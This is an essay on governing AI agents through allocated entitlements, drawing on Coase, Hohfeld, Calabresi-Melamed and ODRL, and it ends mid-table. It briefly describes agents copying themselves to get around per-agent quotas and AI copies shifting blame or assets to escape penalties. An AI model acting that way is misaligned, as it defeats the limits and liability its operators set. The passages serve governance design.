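# Constraining AI agents by allocating entitlements rather than outcomes

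## What it means to give agents entitlements instead of outcomes

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents shop, negotiate, write software and query databases, often on machines and in markets they share with other agents, so one agent's work can slow another's or cost it money. The designer, who sets the agents' rules and may be a platform, firm, developer or state, can respond by prescribing outcomes. The designer can instead allocate entitlements, which determine who may use, exclude others from, transfer or block something, and let the agents bargain over the rest. This approach comes from law and economics, mainly from the British economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that neighbours who can bargain freely will settle a nuisance in the most valuable way, whichever of them the law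 favours. Few researchers have tried the whole approach on AI agents, and much of the support for it is theory about people and firms.

### Three ways to instruct an agent

Take a database that two agents share. Agent A wants to send it a large batch of queries. While the batch runs, agent B gets its answers late, and B's principal loses money. The operator of the database is the designer here, and could give A any of these instructions:

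- Reach this result: "keep every agent's waiting time under a second."
- Never cause that result: "never slow another agent."
- Act only within these rights unless the holder agrees otherwise: "send up to 100 queries a minute; for anything above that, get B's consent."

The instructions about waiting times and about slowing others are outcome constraints, which are rules that require or forbid a result, no matter who causes it. The operator checks compliance by measuring delays, regardless of whether B would gladly have waited in exchange for a small payment.

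The instruction about 100 queries assigns entitlements. An entitlement is a recognised right to use, exclude others from, transfer or block something, which others must respect. A is entitled to send 100 queries a minute, and B is entitled to block any beyond that. To check compliance, the operator looks at what A sent and whether B agreed to any excess. If B's agent sold its consent in the morning, B may wait all afternoon without anyone having broken a rule.

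Economists more often write "property right", and Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) note in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem* that some recent authors use "entitlement" only for the initial allocation. Both terms can suggest ownership of a thing, which is slightly misleading. Coase (1988) observed in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law* that a landowner has the right to carry out "a circumscribed list of actions". Other people may be free to cross the land, and the owner may be unable to build or quarry on it. Coase added that the right to do something harmful, such as making smoke or noise, should be treated like the right to farm. In the database case, A's freedom to slow B would be as much an entitlement as B's freedom from delay.

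### Rights as permitted moves

An entitlement specifies which actions the parties may take and leaves the outcome open. Philosophers and social choice theorists (who study how individual preferences and choices combine into collective decisions) developed this idea in some detail while debating human liberty.

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to others in pursuit of any goal, rather than as goals themselves. If breaking one person's right would prevent five similar breaches elsewhere, someone trying to minimize breaches would break it, while someone under a side constraint would refrain. Consent lifts the constraint, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives the example of a boxer who, by agreeing to a match, waives the right not to be hit on the nose. Nozick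 was writing about the moral rights of persons, but a designer can borrow the structure without supposing that agent B has a moral claim to fast answers.

The formal version uses a game form, which describes the players, the moves open to each, and the outcome of each combination of moves, but not what the players want. One states a right by sorting the moves at each point into permissible and impermissible ones. McQuillin and Sugden (2009), in *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights*, trace this procedural approach to Nozick, to Peter Gärdenfors (1981) and to Sugden's own earlier papers. The economist Amartya Sen's rival account ties rights to outcomes. In his account, a person has a right if, for some pair of social states that differ only in that person's private affairs, society must not choose the one the person likes less while the other is available.

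Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, use an example about shirts to show why the two accounts can give different verdicts. Two people each choose between a white and a blue shirt. Neither knows the other's tastes, so each chooses the shirt that avoids their own worst case. Person 2 would most like to wear blue while the other wears white, but chooses white because the worst case is both wearing blue. Person 1 also chooses white, for similar reasons. Person 2 likes this result less than wearing blue beside the other's white. On Sen's account, society has failed to respect person 2's right, even though person 2 chose the shirt freely. A designer who allocates entitlements has to accept results of this kind. If B's agent sells its consent for too little, the bargain is bad but does not breach B's entitlement.

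The distinction between moves and outcomes is less sharp than this suggests, as Pattanaik and Xu say. One could rewrite B's veto as an outcome constraint by forbidding "any state in which A ran the batch without B's consent". But this rule's description of the outcome includes who agreed to what, so an operator who measured only delays could not apply it.

Pattanaik and Xu also raise a more troublesome objection, which is that some rights depend on motives. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion, and a list of permitted moves cannot distinguish the two dismissals. The same problem could arise between agents. Suppose B refuses consent, and A's principal then raises the price of another service it supplies to B. Each move may be permissible on its own, but the veto has lost much of its value.

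The phrase "unless the holder agrees otherwise" leaves open what the holder gives up by agreeing. McQuillin and Sugden imagine a mine owner who will hire a worker only if the worker attends a certain church. Under one set of rules, signing the employment contract gives up the worker's freedom of worship, and afterwards the two parties must agree to any change in what the worker does on Sunday. Under another, the worker keeps that freedom whatever the contract states. Many formal models record only which outcomes each person or group can guarantee, so they describe the two arrangements identically. A designer who writes "B may consent" therefore has to specify whether B gives up the veto for one afternoon or altogether, and whether A can resell what it has bought.

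All of this work assumes that the players make only permitted moves. McQuillin and Sugden specify no consequences for illegitimate actions, which software agents may well attempt. The game-form account therefore defines an entitlement but does not secure it.

### The bulk-query example

Suppose running the batch of queries is worth 80 to A's principal, and the delay causes B's principal a loss of 50. B can reduce that loss to 30 by buying a cache, a local store of frequent answers. The 30 includes the cache's price and the small delay that remains.

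If A holds the right to run the batch, A runs it. B would pay at most 30 to stop it and A would want at least 80, so they make no deal. B then buys the cache, because losing 30 is better than losing 50. A's principal ends with 80 and B's with −30.

If B has a veto, nothing runs unless the two agree. Without a deal, each gets zero. This is their disagreement point, the position each party is left in when bargaining fails. Running the batch with the cache in place would create a net gain of 80 − 30 = 50, so any payment from A to B between 30 and 80 leaves both better off than no deal. If they split the gain equally, A pays 55, which leaves A's principal with 80 − 55 = 25 and B's with 55 − 30 = 25.

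The outcome constraint "never slow another agent" prevents A from running because A would delay B, even if B would welcome payment for the delay.

| Rule | What happens | A's principal | B's principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A may run | A runs, B buys the cache | 80 | −30 | 50 |
| B holds a veto | A pays 55 and runs, B buys the cache | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| "Never slow another agent" | Nothing runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

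Changing who holds the entitlement moves 55 from one principal to the other, which is more than the whole gain from running the queries. Both principals will therefore care a great deal about who holds it, even though the total does not change.

The outcome constraint is sometimes right. If the batch were worth only 20, running it would destroy value (20 − 30 = −10), so the ban would be correct. Entitlements would also prevent the run. With a veto, B turns down A's best offer of 20, and without one, B pays A between 20 and 30 to stay idle. The ban is right here but wrong in the earlier case, and the operator cannot tell which case it faces without learning how much A would gain and B would lose from the run.

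### The Coase theorem

The example is an instance of the Coase theorem. The delay is an externality, an effect of one party's action on another that the first party does not pay for or get paid for. According to the theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will bargain to an efficient result, and it will be the same whoever holds the right at the start. A result is efficient if it gives the parties counted the largest total value, however they share it.

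*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) starts from the observation that preventing A from harming B harms A, so someone has to decide which of them may harm the other. Its main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops, where a third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the third steer costs $3 in compensation. If the rancher is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd cut to two, and a rancher who keeps the steer gives up that $3. The third steer costs the rancher $3 in both cases, so the herd ends up the same size.

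Coase offered no equations. Deryugina and colleagues set out a short textbook proof, which goes as follows in the terms of the database. Let h be the number of queries A runs, and let φ_A(h) and φ_B(h) be what h is worth in money to each principal. If B holds the veto and makes the offer, B chooses h and a payment T to maximise φ_B(h) + T, subject to A being no worse off than with no queries: φ_A(h) − T ≥ φ_A(0). B will push T up until A is only just willing. That makes T equal to φ_A(h) − φ_A(0), and B is in effect maximising

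φ_A(h) + φ_B(h) − φ_A(0).

If instead A is free to run, A's fallback is φ_A(h\*), where h\* is the number A would choose alone. The same steps leave B maximising

φ_A(h) + φ_B(h) − φ_A(h\*).

The two expressions differ only by a constant, so the same h maximises both, and that h gives the largest sum. In this proof B makes a final offer and takes the entire gain (a price of 80 in the example, compared with 55 under the equal split), but dividing the gain differently would change T but not h.

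The proof needs five conditions, which Deryugina and colleagues list:

1. No wealth effects: what the queries are worth to a principal does not depend on how much money that principal has.
2. Perfect information: each side knows what the other stands to gain or lose.
3. Rationality: each side maximises its own value.
4. No endowment effect: nobody demands more to give up a right than they would pay to get it.
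5. Zero transaction costs, these being the costs of finding the affected parties, negotiating with them and enforcing what was agreed.

Coase also assumed that courts would enforce the bargain, and the proof covers only two parties. Deryugina and colleagues cite a more general proof by Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in which coordination problems prevent the efficient result once either side has several members.

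The theorem joins two claims that can fail separately. The efficiency claim is that bargaining exhausts the gains from trade, and the invariance claim is that the same activity goes ahead whoever starts with the right. Invariance depends heavily on the absence of wealth effects. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, credits the economist Leonid Hurwicz with showing that it depends on preferences of the form "value of the resource plus money", which the proof above assumes. Suppose A's principal has only 20 to spend and cannot borrow. If A holds the right, the batch still runs and the total is 50. If B holds a veto, A cannot pay B's minimum of 30, so the batch does not run and the total is 0. Both results are efficient in the weaker sense that economists call Pareto optimal, which means that, given what the parties can pay, no change would help one without hurting the other.

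Coase thought wealth effects were usually too small to matter. He argued that the prices of land and leases come to reflect a known liability rule, so the rule makes nobody richer or poorer. He made an exception for newly recognised rights, which earlier contracts could not have allowed for, though he expected even these seldom to change how people used the resource. Entitlements among AI agents will often be new in this way, so a designer should expect the first assignment to make some principals richer than others. Where the principals' budgets are tight, the designer should be wary of assuming that resources will be used the same way whoever receives the entitlements first.

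The efficiency claim depends on the parties reaching a deal, which they may not do. Paul Samuelson objected that two parties who can trade only with each other may fall short of the best bargain, for instance because one of them fears that opening talks will upset a tolerable status quo. Coase dismissed most such criticisms as "either invalid, unimportant or irrelevant", but the formal proofs assume away much of what worried Samuelson. In the textbook proof, one side makes a final offer knowing exactly what the other will accept. Lü finds some readings of the theorem false and proves another, but in a model where parties who can make a mutually beneficial swap go on to trade. Bargaining can break down when each side hides its true values.

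### What the designer did not need to know

The operator of the database reached a total of 50 without knowing that the queries were worth 80, that the delay cost 50, or that anybody sold caches. An operator who knew all this could have ordered A to run the queries and B to buy a cache, and reached the same total without any bargaining.

Rules about results go wrong when the designer has only part of this knowledge. In Coase's example, a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. The government taxes the factory $100, and the factory installs a $90 device to avoid the tax. The tax office doesn't know that the neighbours could have avoided the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. Although the tax equals the damage, it leads the factory to spend $50 more than was necessary to prevent it. A better tax would have to track the fall in the total value of production, and Coase could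 not imagine how anyone would collect the data on individual preferences that this required. In the database case, the cache corresponds to the neighbours' cheaper option, and B knows about it and has a reason to buy it.

The operator still has to know what counts as a query, which agent sent it, who holds the right, and whether B really consented. It also has to choose whether to protect the right by requiring B's consent, as here, or by letting A proceed if it pays set compensation. Knowledge of values is still necessary, but the agents must have it instead of the operator. A's agent has to know what the batch is worth to its principal, and B's agent has to think of the cache.

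### When bargaining is costly

Coase disliked that later writers often used the theorem to argue for leaving things to the market. In the 1960 article he called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption" and listed what a deal requires: finding out whom to deal with, offering them terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side keeps it. In 1988 he complained that people called the world of zero transaction costs Coasian, when it was the world of standard economic theory, "one which I was hoping to persuade economists to leave".

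When deals cost something to arrange, the initial assignment of rights affects the total value as well as how it is divided. Suppose a deal between A and B costs 60 to arrange. If B holds a veto, the batch doesn't run, because the deal would cost more than the 50 it creates. If A holds the right to run it, the batch runs without a deal and the total is 50. If the queries are worth 20 instead, the veto is better because it stops the batch without a deal, whereas under A's right B needs a deal to prevent a loss of 10. Coase made the same point with ranchers who could prevent crop damage for $80 and farmers who could prevent it for $50. If no deal is possible, making the ranchers liable wastes $30, but if the two costs are swapped, liability is the better rule.

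He did not conclude from this that markets are generally better. A firm can replace bargaining with a manager's decision, a government can regulate, and sometimes tolerating the harm costs least. He thought regulation was most likely to help where many people are involved, as with city smoke. An outcome constraint on AI agents is a kind of regulation in this sense. It may be the better choice where deals are expensive and the banned result is nearly always worth less than it costs.

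### From straying cattle to personal agents

Coase first made the argument in 1959, in an article on how the United States allots radio frequencies, where one station's signal can interfere with another's. Radio interference is much closer than the cattle example to the problem of agents sharing a database. The economist George Stigler named the Coase theorem in the 1960s. In 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler applied markets and ownership to computing. In their papers on "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, they proposed that programs own and trade processor time and storage and charge one another for services, so that prices would allocate resources in place of a central scheduler.

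Language-model agents have revived the idea on a larger scale, because they might do most of the things on Coase's list cheaply. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) argues that agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. An agent can run many negotiations at once and keep them going for months, since it uses computing power instead of a person's time. If the paper is right, deals that were never worth the trouble will become worth making, and more of the world will resemble the conditions of the theorem.

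They argue only about the direction of transaction costs and leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. They also describe an opposing effect, in which cheap agents make it easier to impose burdens on others. When anyone can send out hundreds of tailored job applications, employers are overwhelmed and find it harder to pick the right candidate. A's bulk queries create the same kind of problem. Falling transaction costs may increase both externalities and the means of bargaining over them, and nobody can tell from theory alone which will grow faster.

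*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* is the fullest proposal for using agents this way. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their circumstances in detail and bargains continually on their behalf over small externalities. In his leading example, the agent of a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and a delivery company's agent works out whether to pay this "clean air fee" or take another route. A neighbour in labour on the way to hospital passes free because the other residents' agents drop their price, whereas a flat ban on emissions would treat her trip the same as the delivery.

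Krier concedes several points to the critics. The agents need a default to bargain from, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Because that default decides who ends up richer, he considers it a constitutional choice that existing law and democratic politics should make. He would keep some community decisions out of the market and give each person an equal vote on them. He also wants the state to define rights and to enforce contracts, since a truck company that agrees to the fee may refuse to pay. He mostly assumes that the agents would bargain well, and the essay reports no trial of the scheme.

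Krier also limits what the agents may trade. Someone who means to release a pathogen would not accept payment to stop, so Krier relies on the state to prevent such acts by prohibiting them outright. Even his ambitious plan for bargaining among agents therefore keeps some outcome constraints, for harms that no payment could compensate for.

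## Writing an entitlement that software can apply

The rule "send up to 100 queries a minute; for anything above that, get B's consent" leaves out details that a person can fill in but the program that admits queries to the database cannot. For example, the rule doesn't specify whether "B" means one running agent or the company behind it, or whether consent B gave this morning still holds tonight. The designer has to settle such points in advance and store the answers where the program can look them up.

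A usable entry needs at least eight fields: the holder, the object, the permitted acts, the conditions, the duration, and whether anyone can delegate, transfer or revoke the entitlement. Some of these already exist in a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) presents the language as a way to state how people may use content and services. An ODRL rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. In W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2*, each rule can have an assigner who grants it, an assignee who receives it, a target, an action and a constraint.

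Software applies such a policy by matching events to rules. Under the formal reading in *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (2026), every event must match some permission and none may match a prohibition, so an act the policy doesn't mention is a breach. This default suits AI agents, which may well try things the designer did not foresee.

Richer rules are harder to interpret and check. *A Formal Foundation for ODRL* examined an early version of the language and found gaps that would leave two parties unable to settle a dispute from the specification. It also proved that deciding whether a permission follows from a set of statements is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. A simpler part of the language avoids this problem. An operator who needs an answer for every query should keep the conditions simple enough to test against a log.

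### Four meanings of "right"

The field for permitted acts is harder to fill in than it looks, because "right" is ambiguous. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers used the word for four different relations between two parties. Each has a counterpart on the other side:

- **Claim and duty.** B has a claim that A stay within 100 queries a minute, so A has a duty to do so.
- **Liberty and no-claim.** A is at liberty to send 100 queries, so B has no claim that A send fewer.
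- **Power and liability.** B can lift A's duty by consenting, so A's position is open to change by B. (This "liability" has nothing to do with paying compensation.)
- **Immunity and disability.** If the operator cannot cut A's quota before the year ends, A has an immunity and the operator a disability.

A liberty does not include a claim. If A only has a liberty to send 100 queries, the operator can let them all time out without breaching a duty to A. To give A a dependable service, the designer has to add a claim against the operator to have the queries answered.

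A party can also keep a power after losing the liberty to use it. Suppose B promises a third agent, C, never to sell consent to A, and then sells it anyway. B still had the power to consent, so A may run its batch, and C's complaint is against B. If the designer wants such a sale to fail, the software must treat the consent as void, because merely forbidding the sale would leave the consent valid.

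*DPCL* (Sileno, van Binsbergen and colleagues, 2022) turns Hohfeld's relations into a template for code and illustrates it with a library. A member has the power to borrow a book, and borrowing creates a record with a lender, a borrower, an item and a deadline one month away. The borrower then has a duty to return the book. If the deadline passes, the lender gains a power to fine the borrower.

Sileno and colleagues point out that somebody has to notice the missed deadline and declare a violation, so they show how to rewrite the deadline as the lender's power to declare one. The database needs the same provision, since a quota has little effect if nobody can declare that A exceeded it. DPCL was still being designed when they described it, and the library example is an illustration that had not been tested in a trial.

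### Using a resource and setting its rules

Hohfeld's relations leave open what the rights are rights to do. For shared resources, Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, distinguished five:

- **Access:** entering the resource.
- **Withdrawal:** taking something from it, such as fish or water.
- **Management:** regulating how people use it, and improving it.
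- **Exclusion:** deciding who gets access.
- **Alienation:** selling or leasing the rights of management or exclusion.

Access and withdrawal let someone use the resource under existing rules, while the other three give control over those rules. In fisheries, people often hold these rights cumulatively. An "authorized user" has access and withdrawal, a "claimant" also has management, a "proprietor" adds exclusion, and an "owner" has all five.

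Alaska's salmon fishers could sell their permits freely, but they were only authorized users because a state commission decided how many permits to issue. Newfoundland's cod fishers were proprietors because they ran a lottery for fishing berths and admitted only local people to it, but could not sell that authority. Members of a lobster cooperative in Ascension Bay, Mexico, were owners because they could sell control of their patches of the bay to one another.

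Agent A's principal is an authorized user of the database, and would remain one even if the operator let it sell its quota. B's veto is a small part of the management right, since it lets B decide how much one other user may take. The operator keeps the rest. If the operator records these rights separately, an agent that buys up quota does not also gain a say in how large the quotas are. Withholding the right to sell does not necessarily discourage upkeep. Schlager and Ostrom found that proprietors, who lack that right, often had enough incentive to make long-term investments in the resource.

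### Delegation, transfer and revocation

An agent usually exercises an entitlement that belongs to its principal. *Delegation Rights* (2026) narrowly defines the right of people to send agents to use their online accounts. The user remains the account holder and can withdraw the agent's permission at any time. The agent can do nothing the user could not do, and the right concerns only whether a machine may act for the user. In a transfer, by contrast, the buyer becomes the holder and the seller cannot simply take the entitlement back.

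Ordinary instructions rarely set such limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that "triage these tickets" states a goal but sets no machine-checkable limits on operations, recipients, time or further delegation. The agent infers the steps, and the permission a tool finally acts on may be broader than what the user granted.

Several proposals add the missing bounds. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), access to sensitive systems lasts only as long as the task, and an agent that passes on work also passes on narrower permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) limits how many times agents may delegate onward and includes delegations that need approval from several principals. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) represents a delegation as a digital credential that a human owner issues to one agent. The credential expires on a set date unless the owner revokes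 it sooner. Enforcement includes checking such credentials, but the designer must first decide what they should contain.

### The bulk-query entitlement in full

With these distinctions, the operator can write out B's veto.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Holder | B's principal, identified by its account |
| Held against | A's principal, counting every agent and copy that works for it |
| Object | Capacity of the database that A would use beyond 100 queries per clock minute |
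| Claim and duty | A must not exceed 100 queries in any minute without B's recorded consent |
| A's liberty | A may send up to 100 queries a minute, whatever delay they cause B |
| B's power | B may consent to a named batch, giving a maximum rate, a start and end time, and a price |
| Conditions | Consent takes effect once the operator has logged it and received A's payment |
| Duration | The veto lasts one year; each consent ends with its batch or at its end time, whichever comes first |
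| Immunity | The operator cannot cancel the veto or change A's quota during the year |
| Delegation | B's principal may authorize one agent to give consent; that agent may not delegate further |
| Transfer | B may not sell the veto itself, and A may not resell a consent |
| Revocation | B may not revoke a consent after A has paid; B's principal may dismiss its agent at any time, but earlier consents stand |
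| Breach | B or the operator may declare a breach, using the operator's log as evidence |

Suppose A's 101st query of the minute arrives at 14:03:20. The operator's program counts the queries all of A's agents have sent since 14:03:00. It then looks for a paid consent that names this batch, covers this time and allows this rate. If it finds one, it admits the query. Otherwise, it refuses the query.

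Most of these entries could have been different. If the veto were tradable, for example, it might end up with someone who values it more, but A would then have to find out whom to ask. McQuillin and Sugden's mine owner raised the question of how much a party gives up by consenting. Under the table, B gives up its veto over one batch.

The table omits B's lowest acceptable price. The batch costs B's principal 30 even with a cache, so the principal would tell its agent to accept no less than 30. If the shared entry included that figure, A's agent could read it and offer exactly 30. But if A cannot see it, A cannot tell whether B's agent was following instructions when it sold a consent for 25. Hohfeld's distinction between power and liberty suggests a solution. B's agent can have the power to consent at any price but owe its own principal a duty not to go below 30. A can then rely on the consent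 it bought, and B's principal bears the risk that its agent is careless.

### Why data needs different entries

Database capacity is rival, meaning that one user's share is unavailable to others while they use it. The operator can allocate it in queries per minute and reassign each share when its period ends. Data is not rival. If A copies B's customer records, B still has them, and A can easily make a thousand more copies. A limit on how often A may fetch the records would therefore do little to protect B. The entitlement has to cover what A does with the records, such as reading them, publishing them, training a model on them or passing them on.

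ODRL can already express entitlements of this kind. One of W3C's worked examples permits distributing a film only to mobile devices, so that permission does not cover distribution from a website.

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that agents negotiate such terms for authors, which it calls "agentic copyright". In its example, a novelist named Alice has an agent, ALICE AI, that holds her writings and her rules. The agent might allow non-commercial text mining for free and charge $0.10 for commercial use. A search company that wants one paragraph for a summary, or a developer that wants the novel as training data, would send its request to ALICE AI. The agent would check the proposed use against Alice's rules, then grant access, refuse it or suggest other terms.

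Jurcys and Fenwick expect such deals to become cheap to arrange because agents could find one another through standard protocols, negotiate within preset terms and control access to content that is private by default. They have launched two online chatbots, trained on their own publications, for students and social media followers. The chatbots do not yet charge, so they demonstrate the interface but do not test the market.

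The proposal depends heavily on keeping the content private. A crawler can copy a novel from the open web without contacting Alice's agent, and a "noai" tag on the page works only if the crawler's operator honours it. Copyright law also limits what she can sell. In the United States, the fair use doctrine permits some copying without the author's consent, and in March 2026 the White House took the position that this includes training AI models, but left the question to the courts. If the courts agree, developers have a liberty to train on published works, and Alice has no claim to waive. Her agent could still charge for access to texts she has kept private.

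Duration and revocation also need more thought for data than for machines. When an operator ends A's use of a machine at six o'clock, the capacity is free again, but when a licence to train a model on a text expires, the model has already been trained on it. The designer has to specify whether the developer must then delete its copies of the text, stop using the model, or only refrain from further training.

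The holder field can also cause trouble. Jurcys and Fenwick describe a co-authored work where one author's agent grants a licence and the other's refuses, so the request stalls. For joint holders, the designer should add a decision rule, such as requiring both to agree or letting either one license the work and share the fee. Even a sole holder with clear rights may fail to make a deal. If ALICE AI offers a discount only after three refusals and the buyer's agent stops negotiating after two, they will never agree, even when a lower price would suit both.

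### Holders that can be copied

Suppose the operator had written "each agent may send 100 queries a minute". A's principal could start nine copies of its agent and send 1,000 queries a minute in total without asking B. The table above avoids this by counting queries per principal. In a market where agents have their own accounts, the designer must decide whether a copy counts as a new holder.

In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) built a small simulation of this choice. Sixteen providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software served eight requesters, who posted 64 route-planning tasks with the payment already set aside. The software was easy to copy, but computing power was scarce, and the tasks competed for four slots. They ran the same scenario under three sets of rules.

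| Rules | Owner of the copied skill | Who owes the work | Who receives payment | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task market | The copy, as a new supplier | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| Copy-and-clear | The original provider, who licenses it | A temporary executor without an account | The original provider | 24, plus 64 temporary executors |
| Fission and succession | The copy, as a successor | The original and its copy jointly | Whichever of them does the work | 40 |

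In each of the 64 attempts, the match between task and computing slot, the route, the search steps, the verification result and the completion time were the same under all three. Someone with a full log of what the software did could not have worked out who owned the copies, who would have been at fault for a failure, or whom to pay. The designer has to record those facts separately, before the agents act.

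The run could not show which rules work best. Every task succeeded, so the run did not test what happens when an original and its copy jointly fail to deliver. The providers also began with empty accounts, so the rule that a successor does not inherit its source's balance had no effect. Gurney and Morstatter state that the simulation provides no evidence about efficiency or incentives.

If every copy counts as a new supplier with its own 100 queries, copying defeats the database quota. Under the licensing rules, copies add no holders, so the quota doesn't change. Succession would require a further rule on whether the copy shares the original's quota or receives another. The simulated successors inherited commitments but not money, and a quota could reasonably be treated like either.

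### Thin and thick identity

Tying the quota to A's principal works only if the operator can tell which agents act for that principal. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link between an AI's action and a responsible human "thin" identity, and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers. The link will often be hard to establish, because people who expect to be held liable have reason to hide it, and starting another copy of an agent is far easier than setting up a false company.

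The more ambitious "thick" identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the AI as well as its owner. Arbel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to what Betty did, or transfer her assets to Betty before anyone can seize them. The law should treat them as two agents in the first case and one in the second. Outsiders cannot easily tell which case applies to AI systems, since copies may share goals or diverge, and different goals can produce similar behaviour.

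Their solution is the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity owned by humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its human owners would have to disclose their identity, which would solve the problem of thin identity. Each act on its behalf would need a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other AIs. The A-corp would be the holder in the table's terms, and the AIs running it would act under delegation, so copying one of them would not create another holder.

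Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop inside the A-corp over time. AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so a manager would give broad permissions only to AIs that share its goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and close. This prediction comes from economic reasoning, and its weak point is that AI managers would have to recognise which other AIs share their goals. The paper itself lists the difficulty of inferring goals from behaviour among the reasons why identifying AIs is hard. Competition might remove the worst-run A-corps, but some could do considerable damage first. Enforcement also depends on whether the threat of losing assets would make an AI comply.

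Argentina's government has already taken up part of the idea. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, discusses a bill the government sent to Congress on May 29, 2026, which would create companies run entirely by AI agents and make those companies answer for harm with their assets. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to economic and political systems. The post replies that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least make them traceable. It faults the bill for omitting a registry, digital keys and disclosure of owners, without which a victim might never find the right company to sue.

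A database operator needs much less than thick identity. It can accept queries only from known accounts and bill the principal behind each account. Thick identity matters when agents hold assets or obligations that their principals do not closely control.

### Language models as judges of ownership

No designer can list every object in advance. Suppose B's agent stores answers that A's batch produced, and a third agent wants to use them. If the operator's records don't cover the stored answers, the agents might rely on their own intuitions about who owns them. Evidence on such intuitions in language models suggests that this would be a mistake.

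*Who Owns That?* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how 108 people recruited in China and 24 configurations of language models judge ownership. Its test, the Competing Ownership Attribution Task (COAT), has 42 scenarios in which two to four parties have some claim to the same thing. In one, a smith forges a sword from someone else's iron. Respondents divide 100 points among the claimants according to how strongly the thing belongs to each. The models answered every scenario five times.

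Overall, a model's answer matched a person's about as closely as another person's did. Similarity is one minus the average share of points that would have to move to make two answers match. It averaged 0.700 between two people and 0.698 between a person and a model. Between two models it averaged 0.829, so the models agreed with one another much more than people did.

The models also divided ownership more evenly than people did, averaging 0.788 against 0.506 on a scale where 0 gives everything to one claimant and 1 gives all claimants equal shares. Such divisions are of little use to an agent that needs to know whose permission to ask. If it judges that the stored answers are 60% A's and 40% B's, it still has to decide whether A's consent is enough.

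The models' agreement could hide disputes between people. People split into camps in 14 of the 42 scenarios, whereas models did so in five. When a couple shared a tent that one of them had bought, one camp of people gave the buyer about half the points and another gave the buyer all 100. The models gave the buyer 70, which matched neither camp. In the sword scenario, the models agreed with the larger camp and gave the smith 70 points, while a smaller camp gave the smith 14. Two agents built on similar models might therefore agree on who owns something when their principals would have disagreed, and neither principal would learn that there was anything to contest.

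The models sometimes disagreed with a view that people shared. In one scenario, a person uncovers a piece of amber but loses it to a wave before picking it up, and someone else later finds it. People typically gave the later finder all 100 points. The models split into two groups, one giving the later finder 40 points and the other 70. The models also responded less than people did to the value of materials. As the material changed from grass to gold, people cut the maker's share by 43 points, while models cut it by 21.

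The scenarios mostly involve everyday objects, and nobody has tested whether the models would act on these judgments. Results could differ for stored query answers or computing time, or with people from other countries. But even a model that matched people perfectly would not solve the designer's problem, because people disagree about many of these cases. Someone with authority over the resource has to choose a holder and record the choice, though what would make that choice fair is a separate question. Until the choice is recorded, no permission covers the stored answers, so under ODRL's default the third agent has to ask the operator before using them.

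## Choosing between consent, compensation and prohibition

The written-out entry for the bulk queries gave B's principal a right against excess queries and required A to get B's consent before sending any. The operator could instead let B's principal keep the right but allow A to run the batch without asking, provided A pays compensation that the operator sets.

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, separated these two choices. They argued that the law has to decide which side of a conflict to favour, because otherwise the stronger side wins. It then has to decide how to protect the winner, and they described three forms of protection:

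- **Property rule:** others may take the entitlement only with the holder's consent, at a price the holder accepts.
- **Liability rule:** others may take it without consent if they pay compensation set by a third party.
- **Inalienability rule:** the holder may not transfer it, even willingly.

Consent, compensation and prohibition can all apply to the same entitlement. A buyer needs the owner's consent to acquire a house, the government can take the house if it pays compensation, and the law may refuse to recognise a sale if the owner was drunk. B's veto combines consent and prohibition, since B may sell its consent to a particular batch but may not sell the veto itself.

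### The bulk queries under five rules

Calabresi and Melamed's main example is a polluter and a neighbour. Legal writers had discussed three rules for such cases: the neighbour can forbid the pollution, the neighbour can collect damages, or the polluter can carry on until the neighbour pays it to stop. Calabresi and Melamed identified a fourth, under which the neighbour can stop the pollution but must compensate the polluter.

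The table below shows the results of the four rules and of a ban on selling, with A as the polluter and B as the neighbour. The batch is still worth 80 to A's principal and costs B's principal 50, or 30 with a cache. The table assumes that the operator knows these values and that the agents make no deal.

| Holder and protection | What the agents may do | What happens | A's principal | B's principal | Total |
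|---|---|---|---|---|---|
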